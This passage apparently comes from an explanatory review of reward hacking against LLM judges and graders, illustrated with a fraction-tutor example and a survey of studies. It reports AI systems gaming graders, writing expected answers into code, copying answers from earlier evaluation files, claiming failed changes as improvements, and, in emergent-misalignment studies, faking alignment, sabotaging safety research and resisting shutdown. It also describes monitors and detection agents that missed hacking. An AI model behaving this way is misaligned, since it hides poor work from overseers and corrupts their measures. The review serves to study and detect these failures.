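| HealthBench, blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 | 68–79 |
| HealthBench, certain words | 0.91 | 91 | 91–95 |
| VerInstruct, certain words | 1.09 | 116 | 115–161 |
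| VerInstruct, fixed layout | 0.86 | 301 | 301–443 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 460–466 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 478–492 |

Lower odds ratios do go with later onsets. But the highest ratio is 1.09, so no feature was much more common in good answers than in poor ones. The table is therefore better evidence that policies find features of poor answers slowly than that they find features of good answers quickly.

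The evidence also comes from only six runs. The rank correlation between odds ratio and onset is −0.83, and six unrelated pairs of numbers would give a correlation at least that strong, in either direction, about 6 percent of the time. The two latest onsets were both in self-praise runs, so something else about self-praise, such as how seldom the model does it unprompted, could explain them equally well.

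The researchers repeated two of the settings with a smaller and a larger bonus. They state that the relationship held at every bonus size, but their figures don't support this.

| Bonus | Fixed layout on VerInstruct: odds ratio | Onset | Certain words on HealthBench: odds ratio | Onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.88 | 316 | 0.79 | 133 |
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 301 | 0.91 | 91 |
| 1.0 | 0.95 | 262 | 0.87 | 70 |

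At bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0, the layout had the higher odds ratio, so the policy should have found it first, but it found the layout more than 180 steps later. When the researchers calculated the ratios from the first 30 steps instead of the first 60, the layout had the higher ratio at all three bonus sizes. The mechanism still makes sense, but the evidence for it is weak.

### How fast a feature spreads

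Once a policy has found a feature, it can start using it much more often within a few steps. On HealthBench, the share of answers with the rewarded closing phrases rose from 20 to 60 percent in 18 steps. Of the six runs, only the one with the fixed layout on VerInstruct was slow, taking 140 steps to go from 20 to 30 percent.

Wang and colleagues think the layout spread slowly because it was hard for a small model to write. They asked Qwen3-4B directly for each feature 300 times and had the biased judges check the results. The model produced the certain words every time, the blessing phrases 98.7 percent of the time and the self-praise 95 percent of the time, but the layout only 66 percent of the time. Only one feature spread slowly, so their explanation covers a single case, though it agrees with the effort model from the theory section.

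The size of the bonus mattered less than one might expect. In the table, a larger bonus appears to bring the onset forward, but part of that may be an artefact of how onset is defined, because the gap equals the bonus multiplied by the share of answers that earn it. If the thresholds stay the same, a gap of 0.10 requires a third of answers to have the feature when the bonus is 0.3, but only a tenth when it is 1.0.

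Counting the features directly avoids the problem. The closing phrases reached a 20 percent share at step 139 with the smallest bonus and at step 80 with the largest, so the size of the bonus mattered for them. It made little difference for the layout, which reached that share at steps 171 and 169. This may be partly because GRPO divides by the spread of scores, which can hide how large the bonus is.

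### What the policies lost

The researchers then tested the trained policies on benchmarks that had no planted bonus. The table shows scores for instruction following after training on VerInstruct and for medical answers after training on HealthBench.

| Policy | Instruction following | Medical answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| Trained without a bonus | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Bonus for certain words | 27.3 | 44.4 |
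| Bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |
| Bonus for fixed layout | 27.3 | (no hacking) |
| Bonus for blessing phrases | (no hacking) | 43.2 |

All three hacked policies became worse at following instructions than the untrained model. In medicine, only the self-praising policy became worse than the untrained model. The other two improved, but by less than the policy trained without a bonus, so in medicine their bonuses wasted training more than they did damage. Self-praise was the last feature the policies found and the most harmful on both benchmarks, so when a hack appears is not a reliable guide to how serious it is.

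Someone testing only on a general benchmark could easily have missed the loss. After training on VerInstruct, the self-praising policy scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, against 8.5 for the policy trained without a bonus. Wang and colleagues suggest that the benchmark's judge may reward some of the same habits. After training on HealthBench, the self-praising policy scored lower, at 8.5 against 10.6.

### Finding the onset from the logs

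A developer using a real judge has a log of prompts, answers and scores, but no clean score for comparison. Wang and colleagues tested whether a language model could find the onset of reward hacking from such a log, using their runs in which the onset was already known. Their detection agent, RHDA, reads answers from different steps, forms a hypothesis about what is changing, and writes small programs to count how often the suspected feature occurs. It has access to the rubric but not to the clean score or the planted feature.

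With Qwen3.5-plus as the underlying model, the agent's estimates were off by an average of 20 steps across the six runs. Most of that error came from the fixed layout, which the agent dated to step 383 instead of 301, still inside the range of 301 to 443. In the other five runs it was off by at most 16 steps, and an average run cost about five cents. Claude Code, a general coding agent given the same logs and a prompt about reward hacking, was off by an average of 33 to 70 steps, depending on its underlying model.

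A simpler monitor read three answers, along with the policy's reasoning, at each of 16 fixed steps. It raised no alarm in three of the six runs, and showing it the scores as well didn't help. A single answer that ends with "feel free to ask" looks normal, and the problem becomes visible only in comparison with answers from earlier in training, when the phrase was rare. An exploratory version of the agent compared only the first and last checkpoints. It correctly concluded that hacking had occurred, but dated it to step 631 instead of 116.

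A person can also use the successful method by finding a suspicious habit in the late answers, counting it at widely spaced steps, and then reading closely around the point where the count starts to rise sharply.

All six logs contained hacking, however, so the test doesn't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm about a run without hacking. The two settings without hacking would have helped measure that. The agent's diagnoses were also less reliable than its dates. In the run that rewarded blessing phrases, one version of the agent blamed growing length, and in a run that rewarded self-praise it blamed the format. A developer who trusted those diagnoses might have fixed the wrong part of the judge.

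### Whether gaming one grader carries over

CHERRL plants a bias in the judge. Researchers can also plant a habit in the model by training it on examples of gaming, then give it different tasks to see whether the habit carries over. If it does, a tutor that has learned to please one lenient judge might look for weaknesses in the next judge.

Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025) did this in *School of Reward Hacks*. They wrote more than a thousand examples in which an assistant games the grading of a short, harmless task, such as writing a poem or a simple function. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, describe one of these tasks, which is to write a thank-you note that is scored on how many phrases like "grateful" it contains. A version for the fraction lesson might ask for an explanation and mention that the grader counts the word "because". An answer that games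 the grading would repeat "because" without explaining fractions.

Taylor and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B on these examples, and trained control models on good-faith answers. The models trained on the gaming answers also gamed tasks they hadn't seen in training. They tended to choose less knowledgeable graders when given a choice, and when they had to write their own reward function, they wrote one that gave them a high reward.

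The preference for weak graders is the most important result for LLM judges, because a learned habit of adding the word "because" wouldn't produce it. But the models learned by imitating finished examples, whereas a policy in reinforcement learning has to discover the trick itself. And since the prompts include the scoring rule, a model could reasonably treat it as part of the request. If a user asks for a note and says it will be marked on the number of grateful phrases, an assistant may include many of them simply to be helpful. Khursheed and colleagues found that gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, often gamed these tasks before they had trained it to hack.

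*Correct, Don't Delete* (Epifano, 2026) used the same dataset and also planted the habit. Training on it raised the model's average hacking score, as rated by a judge, by 42.6 points. Epifano then tried either replacing or deleting the gaming answers in a quarter of the examples. Replacing them left the score 21 points lower than deleting them did, though with three runs of each the uncertainty was wide, from 8 to 34 points.

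A model may learn to cheat from very few examples. *Countdown-Code* (2026) describes an arithmetic puzzle that a model solves by writing code, but where it can also tamper with the test that checks the solution. When 1 percent of the fine-tuning examples showed such tampering, models learned to do it, and according to *Countdown-Code* the habit resurfaced in later reinforcement learning. The trained models then gamed HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, where between 5 and 40 percent of their solutions that passed the visible tests looked like exploits.

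The models overrode the checker on the puzzle, but on HumanEval they wrote the expected outputs of the visible tests into their programs. *Countdown-Code* interprets this as a general disposition to exploit proxies. However, both tricks are common ways to cheat on programming tests, so a model could have learned that family of tricks without learning anything about rewards in general.

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* offers evidence on which reading is right. The project has 26 kinds of exploitable checker for coding problems, so the researchers could train models on some exploits and test them on others. After training, GPT-OSS models used the unfamiliar exploits more often, whether or not they were asked to. Qwen models did so only when explicitly told to hack, so they had apparently become better at hacking without becoming more inclined to do it.

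Reward hacking seems to transfer less easily from code to ordinary text. Khursheed and colleagues trained gpt-oss-20b in coding environments that it could exploit, and its rate of hacking on new coding problems with impossible tests rose from 3 to 38 percent. On the text tasks from *School of Reward Hacks*, the rate rose only slightly, perhaps partly because it was already high. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls reward hacking "highly generalizable", which is fair for transfer between coding tasks but goes beyond what these results show for transfer between code and prose.

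### From gaming to other misbehaviour

Taylor and colleagues also found that GPT-4.1, although trained on harmless examples, went on to misbehave in ways unrelated to grading. It wrote fantasies about setting up a dictatorship, encouraged a user to poison her husband and tried to avoid being shut down. Researchers use the term *emergent misalignment* for cases where training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to many other kinds. The effect was much less clear in the other models, and Taylor and colleagues describe their evidence as preliminary.

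MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a similar effect in 2025 under more realistic conditions. They gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it by reinforcement learning in Anthropic's production coding environments. Once the model had learned to hack, it also pretended to be aligned, sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals. The most reliable remedy was *inoculation prompting*, which means telling the model during training that hacking is acceptable. The model still hacked, but it mostly didn't develop the wider misbehaviour.

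Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced both results with an open model, Llama-3.3-70B. They used 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, so that a correct program would fail, and told the model about the possible hacks. They scored misalignment using simulated conversations and two scenarios, one in which the model could blackmail someone to stop a monitoring system and one in which it could frame a colleague to expand its own role. In runs where the model learned to hack, it ended up hacking nearly every time, and its misalignment scores rose at about the same point in training. The scores didn't rise in runs where the model never learned to hack. With an inoculation prompt, hacking models scored about the same as models that hadn't learned to hack.

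The researchers also tried to inoculate the model before it learned to hack, by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that present reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. The model then spoke well of hacking and held to that view in debate. After learning to hack, though, it was more misaligned than without the documents. Its overall misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs with the documents, and from 0.25 to 0.36 across runs without them. The documents had already raised one component of the score before any hacking, but the difference remained when the researchers left that component out.

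Other attempts have failed to reproduce the wider effect, or reproduced it only in some models and some runs. Researchers have trained large open models until they hacked frequently across many coding environments, and found essentially no misbehaviour beyond the hacking. Jose and Stastny mention an external replication in which inoculation prompting had no measurable benefit. These experiments differ in the model, how it learns about the hacks and the variety of hacks, and no one has yet established which of these differences matters.

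The success of inoculation prompting suggests that the wider effect depends on whether the model has learned that it is doing something forbidden. In the coding experiments this is often obvious, since a program that exits before its tests run is hardly an honest attempt. A tutor that adds "Great question!" because a judge rewards it may not learn this, because nothing in its training marks the praise as cheating. It would then probably carry the praise into other conversations, but not develop unrelated behaviour such as blackmail. CHERRL's policies would be good for testing this, since it is known when and why they began hacking, but Wang and colleagues tested only how well they performed.

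## Loops without training: revision, prompt rewriting and long-running agents

A model can also game a judge without any change to its weights. In revision and prompt rewriting, the judge's feedback either enters the model's *context* (the text it reads before it writes) or determines which version the next one builds on. Researchers call it *in-context reward hacking* when feedback in the context leads a model to raise the score without improving the work.

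Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, compares these routes with training. Best-of-N selection limits how much a model's output can change, because the KL divergence from the original model is at most log N − (N − 1)/N, or 1.84 nats for sixteen drafts. A limit on prompt length gives no comparable guarantee, because one added line can transform a model's answers and a long addition may hardly affect them.

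### Three rounds with the fraction lesson

Suppose the lenient judge comments on the plain draft of the fraction lesson and a model revises the draft. A program keeps each revision unless the score falls.

| Version | What the model changes | Lenient judge | Careful judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (plain draft) | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Round 1 | Adds a question that checks understanding | 0.92 | 0.92 |
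| Round 2 | Adds praise and headings | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Round 3 | Shortens the explanation to a statement of the rule | 1.00 | 0.58 |

In round 1, the judge's feedback is that nothing checks whether the pupil has understood, and the model adds a good question. In round 2, the feedback is that the tone should be warmer and the layout clearer. The lesson is now somewhat better than the plain draft and has the maximum score. In round 3, the feedback is that the lesson has become long for a twelve-year-old. The model cuts the argument about pieces and leaves "we flip it and multiply" under the heading "Why it works". The lenient judge counts this as an explanation, so the program keeps the change.

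All three comments were reasonable, and the damage came in round 3, the only round in which the score didn't change. A program that kept only revisions with a higher score would have rejected that revision. But it would have accepted a single revision that both added the headings and cut the explanation, since that would have raised the score from 0.92 to 1.00.

### An essay edited five times

Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, ran a revision loop on 23 personal essays that students had written for college applications. The same model acted as judge and author. It scored each essay from 1 to 10 on grammar and punctuation, depth, detail and style, gave an overall score and suggested improvements, then used the scores and comments to rewrite the essay. Each essay went through five rounds of editing. The models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4,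 which developers have long since replaced.

The researchers hired 23 people with humanities backgrounds to rate the drafts with the same rubric. Three of them rated each draft, and nobody saw two drafts from the same sequence, so they couldn't reward a draft for improving on the previous one or for following advice.

GPT-3.5's scores in the loop started close to the human scores and then rose well above them. The human scores fell in the last round. Only on grammar and punctuation did both sets of scores rise throughout. On the other items, the human scores either improved for one round and then levelled off, or declined in the last few rounds. The judge and the people may have agreed about grammar because it has clearer right answers than depth or style.

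One sequence of revisions in the paper suggests what earned the points. A student describes a choral-speaking practice to which almost nobody came, and writes that the sky was brightening but "I felt a shadow enveloping me". The first revision replaces this image with "an overwhelming sense of disappointment", and the judge raises the detail score from 5 to 8 and the style score from 5 to 7. The judge's feedback then calls for deeper reflection, so the next revision adds two sentences about trust and leadership after the student's joking last line, and the depth score rises from 7 to 9. In the next round, the author returns the essay unchanged, and the judge lowers depth to 8 and detail from 9 to 7.

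### What the judge had already read

Those last two scores show that the judge's verdict depended on more than the text it was scoring. Pan and colleagues tested this by also giving each draft to a second judge, which used the same model and rubric but did not see the conversation. Its scores stayed close to the human scores.

This is hard to reconcile with the simplest explanation, that the drafts exploited a weakness in GPT-3.5, because the fresh judge would have had the same weakness. Pan and colleagues suggest that the author and the judge, as two copies of one model with increasingly similar contexts, drift towards the same misreadings of the rubric. A judge that has its own earlier advice in context may also raise its score because the new draft follows that advice. If so, much of the inflation came from the history in the judge's context and little from the essays themselves.

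The researchers also varied how many earlier rounds they showed each role, either one or three. When the author and the judge were shown the same number, the judge's scores diverged from the human scores, and more so with three rounds than with one. When the numbers differed, the gap was no longer statistically significant. Sharing the same context therefore seemed to matter more than its length. This counts against the compliance explanation, because a judge shown three rounds should detect that the author followed its advice, however many rounds the author is shown. But each combination covered only 23 essays per model, so the gap may still be real where it wasn't significant.

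GPT-4 showed less of the effect. It also gave higher scores than the human raters did, but the human ratings rose again in the later rounds.

*Feedback Loops with Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (2024), by a different Pan (Alexander Pan, with Jones and colleagues), describes another kind of harm. In it, a model repeatedly revised tweets to make them more engaging, and the tweets also became more toxic. The revisions did increase engagement, but the score left out toxicity, so a more accurate measure of engagement would not have prevented the harm. The essay judge, by contrast, misjudged the quality it was scoring.

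### Revision loops with newer models

No published study appears to have repeated the essay experiment with 2025 or 2026 models and human ratings of every draft, though later studies cover parts of it.

In *Vibe Patenting* (2026), agents drafted patents for nine inventions and revised them over several rounds. When a fast-drafting agent could read the judge's report, its score from that judge rose from 5.43 to 6.71, compared with 6.33 when it revised without the report. Revision alone therefore accounted for 0.90 of the 1.28-point gain, and the report for the other 0.38. When the model was set to reason at length, the report added 0.45 points. The agent may have used the report to fix real faults in the patents, or to learn what this judge scores highly. The researchers caution against treating the gains as equivalent to gains under professional evaluation.

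The same doubt applies to scientific papers. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), language models reviewed papers, and the rejected ones were revised according to the reviews. The average score rose from 5.66 to 6.02 for 35 papers written by people, and from 5.79 to 6.09 for 22 written by language models. The papers may have improved, or they may only have adapted to the reviewers.

Repeated revision seems to achieve little on questions with known answers. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), models revised their own answers up to five times, but the gains in information about the correct answer stopped immediately. The patents that agents revised without the judge's report also improved at first and then levelled off. If revision usually follows this pattern, a rise in the judge's score in the fourth or fifth round is more suspect than a rise in the first.

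Using a judge from another company may not solve the problem. According to *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), when judges have no reference answer, their errors carry over between model families.

### Loops that mistake stagnation for progress

A long-running agent can continue for weeks, whereas a revision loop usually ends after a few rounds. Each change the agent accepts becomes the starting point for the next. If nothing outside the loop checks these changes, the agent can record many improvements that did not happen.

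*When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) tested this with an agent that edited a website's sign-up pages. A simulator calculated how many of a fixed group of artificial users would sign up, based on whether the pages had a clear call to action, the page size, the number of steps a user had to complete, and the length of the text. The agent had no access to the simulator. After each change, the program used either the agent's own report, a stronger model that read the pages and the change, or the simulator itself to decide whether to keep the change. The website started with an average of 33.3 sign-ups. The table shows averages over three runs of six changes each.

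| What decided whether to keep a change | Accepted changes that didn't help | Highest sign-ups reached | Final sign-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own report | 56% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| A stronger model as judge | 44% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| The simulator | 0% (by definition) | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The agent claimed that all 54 of its changes were improvements, but 56 percent were not. In one run, it removed unnecessary steps and rewrote a weak headline, and sign-ups rose from 33 to 104 over three changes. It then added text about the site's popularity, an email field on the first page and a customer's testimonial. Marketers commonly recommend all three, but sign-ups fell to 91. The agent recorded all six changes as improvements.

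The stronger model had instructions to reject changes by default and a warning that decorative additions could do harm. It still accepted four of the ten changes that didn't help and rejected three of the eight that did. Picking nine of the eighteen changes at random would do at least as well about a third of the time.

The same judge made no mistakes on a second task, where success meant meeting five requirements it could check on the page, such as an email field and 40 to 80 words of text. A judge can likewise check whether a lesson includes a worked example, but the lesson doesn't show whether the pupil will still be able to divide by a fraction next month, which is more like the number of sign-ups.

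Park and Choi wrote the simulator's formula, so their choices partly determined the size of the gap. Testimonials aren't among the formula's four properties, so adding one could only make the page longer. Park and Choi argue that the pattern is realistic because, by some reports, about two thirds of the ideas that experts find plausible fail to improve the measured outcome in real online experiments. They call the study a pilot, and three runs per condition is very few.

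The simulator is also a proxy. When the agent removed email verification, sign-ups rose by 7. The judge rejected the change because it would only bring in unverified users. The study counted this as one of the judge's three wrong rejections, though many site owners would have agreed with the judge.

Most of the simulator's benefit seems to have come from discarding the bad changes, rather than from telling the agent how much each change had gained or lost. When Park and Choi withheld the numbers and told the agent only whether the program had kept each change, final sign-ups averaged 110.0 instead of 113.0.

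The idea for the experiment came from a real web service whose agent ran for six weeks and judged its own work by whether it had produced a new analysis. The agent approved all 57 cycles it evaluated, while visits, sign-ups and payments stayed flat or at zero. This is a single anonymous case, but few automated research systems have an outside check that would reveal such a problem. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 working systems and classed nine as closed-loop. Only one of the nine had an externally validated check inside the loop, and that system predates language-model agents.

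### When the loop rewrites the prompt

Any fault in a rewritten prompt affects every later answer. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running loops that rewrote prompts for contract analysis, legal compliance and code assessment. Wahi counts eleven kinds of evaluation failure, but the paper's catalogue lists twelve.

The clearest case of gaming a judge's preferences comes from legal compliance. An agent flagged problems in contracts and explained them, and a judge compared its explanations with those of human reviewers. The judge heavily weighted certain stock terms. The loop rewrote the agent's prompt so that every explanation began with a fixed preamble full of those terms. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1 to 80.0 percent, but the agent's precision in finding problems didn't change.

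Other failures had little to do with taste. In a loop that rewrote a judge's instructions, one rewrite replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge's replies then contained no scores, so the software silently filled in a 3 out of 5 for everything. A constant 3 happened to be slightly closer to the reference ratings than the judge's real scores, with an average error of 0.92 instead of 0.96, so the program chose the broken prompt.

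In another case, faulty software had labelled a contract as compliant even though it lacked tax clauses. The agent correctly flagged the omission, but the judge marked its answer wrong because of that one label. The loop then deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt, removing a skill the agent already had.

Some agents got a perfect score on 47 contract cases without having to persuade a judge, by copying the expected answers from files from earlier evaluations. Without file access, the score was 68.1 percent. The cheating was discovered because one case had a nonsensical expected answer, the full stop in a standard preamble, which no honest agent would have given.

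Reading a rewritten prompt is not enough to know how a model will respond to it. Wahi's system had a separate model review each proposed change. Six times, that model approved a change that then lowered the measured results, once from 88.9 to 33.3 percent. A person might be better at catching bad rewrites before they are used.

All of this comes from one practitioner's case report. The systems are private, the results come from single runs on one family of models, and most of the test sets had fewer than 20 cases. The catalogue shows that these failures can happen outside a laboratory, but not how often they do. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* repeats the preamble example, which doesn't count as a second observation.

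The loops also appear to have done some good. On the largest set, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the 81 cases used for rewriting and by 10.5 points on 19 cases held out from the loop. Wahi regards this as the only result that supports a claim of general improvement. However, 10.5 points on 19 cases is only two cases, and repeating a test without any change could move a result by one case.

### What held-out cases can catch

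Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026), in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, ran an unattended loop first without held-out cases and then with them. The task had known answers, so the loop used no judge. A program had to take an automatic transcript of someone reciting from the Quran, identify the verses, divide the transcript between them, and reject recordings that weren't recitation. Two coding agents, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, each wrote such a program from scratch in three runs. In each run, the agent had an hour or 30 experiments, and kept a change only if it lowered the error score.

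In the first study, the agents were scored on the same 258 recordings they were working on, and the report on each failure included the correct verse numbers. Claude Code stopped after 12 or 13 experiments with an average error of 0.078. Codex continued for up to 30 and reached 0.007, but its programs contained between 19 and 41 verse numbers written directly into the code, while Claude Code's contained none. The instructions did not prohibit writing answers into the code, and one of Codex's programs recognised a single garbled transcript and returned the answer to it.

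For the second study, the researchers changed four things at once. They held out 107 of the recordings, told both agents that some recordings were held out and that memorised answers wouldn't transfer, removed the correct answers from the failure reports, and isolated the runs from one another. They isolated the runs because one Codex run had read another agent's unfinished solution through shared version-control files, and Claude Code had twice saved notes addressed to future runs.

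| Average of three runs | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| First study: error on visible recordings | 0.078 | 0.007 |
| First study: verse numbers in the code (range) | 0 | 19–41 |
| Second study: error on visible recordings | 0.069 | 0.020 |
| Second study: verse numbers in the code | 0 | 0 |
| Second study: error on held-out recordings | 0.121 | 0.251 |
| The same, leaving out the rejection of non-recitation | 0.121 | 0.085 |

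The memorised answers disappeared. In their conclusion, Askarbekuly and colleagues credit this to "one paragraph of disclosure", but they acknowledge elsewhere that their design can't separate the effects of the four changes. Removing the correct answers from the failure reports probably mattered a good deal, since Codex had been copying them into its programs. Measuring the effect of disclosure would require a test that changes nothing else.

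Codex still pushed its error on the visible recordings close to zero in two of its three runs, and most of that gain didn't carry over to new recordings. But the extra effort did no visible harm. Codex was better than Claude Code at identifying and dividing verses in the held-out recordings. Its overall error was worse because one run mistook a non-recitation for recitation, which weighed heavily because the held-out set contained only two non-recitations. The best program had a held-out error of 0.079, compared with 0.760 for the hand-built software in the researchers' own app, and has since replaced that software. An unattended loop can be very useful when it has a sound measure and unseen test cases.

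Held-out cases would catch less if the score came from an LLM judge. Suppose a loop that rewrites a fraction tutor's prompt adds full solutions to the practice questions. New questions would expose that. But if the loop adds instructions to open every lesson with praise and put "Why it works" above a bare statement of the rule, the lenient judge will give full marks on new topics as well. The preamble in Wahi's compliance case would probably have passed a held-out test for the same reason. Exposing that kind of bias requires a second evaluator as well as new lessons.

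## Tutors trained on pedagogical scores and simulated students

A developer can reward a tutor for whether the pupil can solve the problem after the lesson, and also for how highly an LLM judge rates the teaching in the transcript. The tutor can improve the pupil's result by telling her the answer, and can raise the judge's rating by asking questions, offering encouragement and withholding the answer, whether or not she makes progress.

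Training a tutor takes thousands of lessons, so developers usually replace the real student with a *simulated student*, a language model that plays the part. This adds another source of error, because a simulated student may not react to teaching as a real one would.

### A reward for success and a penalty for telling

*From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues, 2025) combined both kinds of reward. The tutor, Qwen2.5-7B, and the student, Llama-3.1-8B, had conversations of up to 16 turns about mathematics problems with a single numerical answer. The student model could solve about 22 percent of the test problems without help.

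After each dialogue, the student model read the whole conversation and wrote eight solutions. The share of correct solutions is the success score, S. A judge, Qwen2.5-14B, also read the conversation, under two sets of instructions. One set asks whether the tutor gave away the answer or the key steps, which is called *answer leakage*. The other asks about style, such as whether the tutor's messages are short and the student does most of the talking. The judge applied each set twice, and A is 1 if all four verdicts were favourable and 0 otherwise. Apart from some small terms for formatting, the reward was

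reward = S + λ (A − 1),

where λ is the penalty for a dialogue that the judge rejects.

Suppose a tutor gives two lessons on 4 ÷ 2/3. In the first, it writes "flip the fraction and multiply, so 4 × 3/2 = 6". All eight of the student's solutions are correct, but the judge rejects the dialogue. In the second, it asks how many pieces of size 2/3 fit into one whole, and then how many fit into four. Five of the eight solutions are correct, and the judge accepts the dialogue.

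| Penalty (λ) | Reward for telling | Reward for asking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 1.5 | −0.50 | 0.63 |

Telling earns a higher reward until λ exceeds 0.375, the difference in the student's success. Since S can't be more than 1, a penalty above 1 gives every accepted dialogue a higher reward than every rejected one.

But the penalty cancels out when the judge rejects all eight dialogues in a GRPO group. The tutor then learns only from the student's success, which favours the dialogue that leaks the most. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues also tried a "hard" version of the reward, in which every rejected dialogue earns −λ regardless of the student's success, so a group of eight rejected dialogues gives the tutor no learning signal.

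### From telling to withholding

The researchers tested the tutors on 500 new problems, and Gemma3-27B, a judge from another model family, checked for leaks. The teaching score in the last column comes from MathTutorBench's reward model, which was not used in training.

| Tutor | Rise in solve rate (points) | Dialogues with a leak | Teaching score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% | −0.2 |
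| λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% | −2.8 |
| λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% | 2.7 |
| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% | 3.9 |
| λ = 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4% | 3.2 |
| λ = 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% | 3.6 |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% | 4.4 |
| Hard version, λ = 1.0 | 12.6 | 5.3% | 4.2 |
| Hard version without the success score | 7.6 | 3.4% | 3.9 |
| GPT-4o | 33.1 | 35.2% | 1.5 |
| LearnLM 2.0 Flash | 4.3 | 0.9% | 6.8 |

Training without a penalty tripled the rate of leakage, despite an instruction to the tutor never to reveal the answer. In one of the paper's examples, this tutor solves an entire equation in its first message. A penalty of 0.5 removed most of the leaks and lowered the student's success by only about 5 points.

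Without the success score, the reward depended only on the judge's approval. The trained tutor rarely leaked answers and scored much better on teaching than before training, but the student's solve rate rose less than with the untrained tutor. LearnLM, a proprietary model specialised for tutoring, shows the same pattern more strongly.

The results don't change smoothly with λ. For example, the tutor leaked more often at 1.0 than at 0.75. The table has one result per setting, so differences between neighbouring rows may be due to chance.

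### What the solve rate measures

The student model could see the conversation when it wrote its solutions. If the tutor had written "= 6", the student only had to copy it, and a copied answer counted the same as one the student worked out. At λ = 0, the student's solve rate rose from about 22 to 58 percent. The tutor's base model solves about 66 percent of such problems on its own, so 58 percent is roughly what one would expect from a student that mostly copies its tutor.

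A rough calculation shows how much of each tutor's gain could come from leaks. The solve rate starts at 22 percent, so a leak can add at most about 78 points on average. The untrained tutor leaked in 29.3 percent of dialogues, which could account for up to 23 points, twice its gain, so its other dialogues may have taught the student nothing. For the tutor trained only on the judge's approval, leaks could explain at most about 3 of the 7.6 points gained. This tutor had the lower solve rate of the two, but it may have been better at guiding the student.

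At λ = 1.5, leaks could explain only about 4 of the 21.2 points, so most of the gain came from dialogues that the leakage judge passed. This is the best evidence in the experiment that the tutor learned to guide the student. But some of the gain could have come from the student working on the problem for longer, and some from partial leaks that the judge missed. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues observed that tutors trained with low penalties also used fragments of the answer, such as "2+3=?".

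One of the paper's examples of good guidance, from the tutor trained at λ = 0.75, shows how giving away an answer can look like teaching. In the problem, someone presses a calculator's square-root key instead of the square key and gets 9, and the student has to find the result they should have got. The number entered was 81, so the answer is 81², or 6,561. The tutor says that the original number must be 9² and asks the student to calculate it. It then wrongly says that the correct answer is 81, adding that "we're not giving the answer away". The student repeats 81, and the tutor congratulates him on working it out on his own.

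The tutor in this dialogue did most of the reasoning and gave a wrong answer. Neither set of instructions tells the judge to check the mathematics. Only the success score depends on correctness, so training a tutor purely on the judge's approval gives it little incentive to be correct.

A low solve rate doesn't prove poor teaching either. The student is a fairly small language model that may fail to use a hint that would help a child. The score also covers only the problem under discussion, immediately after the lesson. A pupil who hasn't solved it by the sixteenth turn may still have understood something she can use later. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues suggest that LearnLM may be too reluctant to reveal anything, but its hints may also suit people better than Llama. The experiment can't separate these explanations. The researchers acknowledge that measuring real learning would require a later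 test on related problems, and that they had not tried the tutors with real students.

Results on MathTutorBench's other tasks suggest that training improved the tutor's teaching style more than its diagnosis of pupils' mistakes. The benchmark's reward model scored the tutor's guidance above a human teacher's in 37 percent of comparisons before training and 57 percent after training at λ = 1.25. The score for locating a pupil's mistake fell from 0.39 to 0.35, and accuracy in correcting mistakes rose only from 4 to 5 percent.

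### Spoiled diagnoses and softened corrections

A medical tutor that avoids giving answers may also leave out a necessary warning. He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ClinTutor-R1*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to lead groups of simulated medical students through patients' cases, as a senior doctor does on a ward round. In early experiments with generic rewards for "education quality", they saw two kinds of reward hacking.

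When the reward emphasised whether the group reached the right diagnosis, the tutor revealed the diagnosis early, the same leak as in mathematics. When the reward emphasised friendliness, the tutor became too agreeable, and sometimes softened or left out the correction when a student proposed something dangerous. The paper doesn't report how often either happened.

The rebuilt reward has seven criteria in three categories. One category covers the structure of the response and whether it ends in an open question to the whole group. Another covers the tutor's private analysis of each student and of the group, and the third covers medical accuracy and safety. The reward is normally the sum of the scores, but a response that is malformed, medically wrong or unsafe gets −15 instead, so a warm tone and a good question can't compensate for dangerous advice. This veto applied to 8–12 percent of responses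 early in training and to fewer than 2 percent later.

The researchers tested the parts of this reward by removing them one at a time and retraining. GPT-4.1 then scored the tutors from 1 to 10 in simulated ward rounds.

| Reward | Teaching strategy | Managing the group | Medical professionalism and safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 8.33 | 8.41 | 8.26 |
| Without the points for accuracy and safety | 8.28 | 8.38 | 7.55 |
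| Without the veto | 8.30 | 8.39 | 6.92 |

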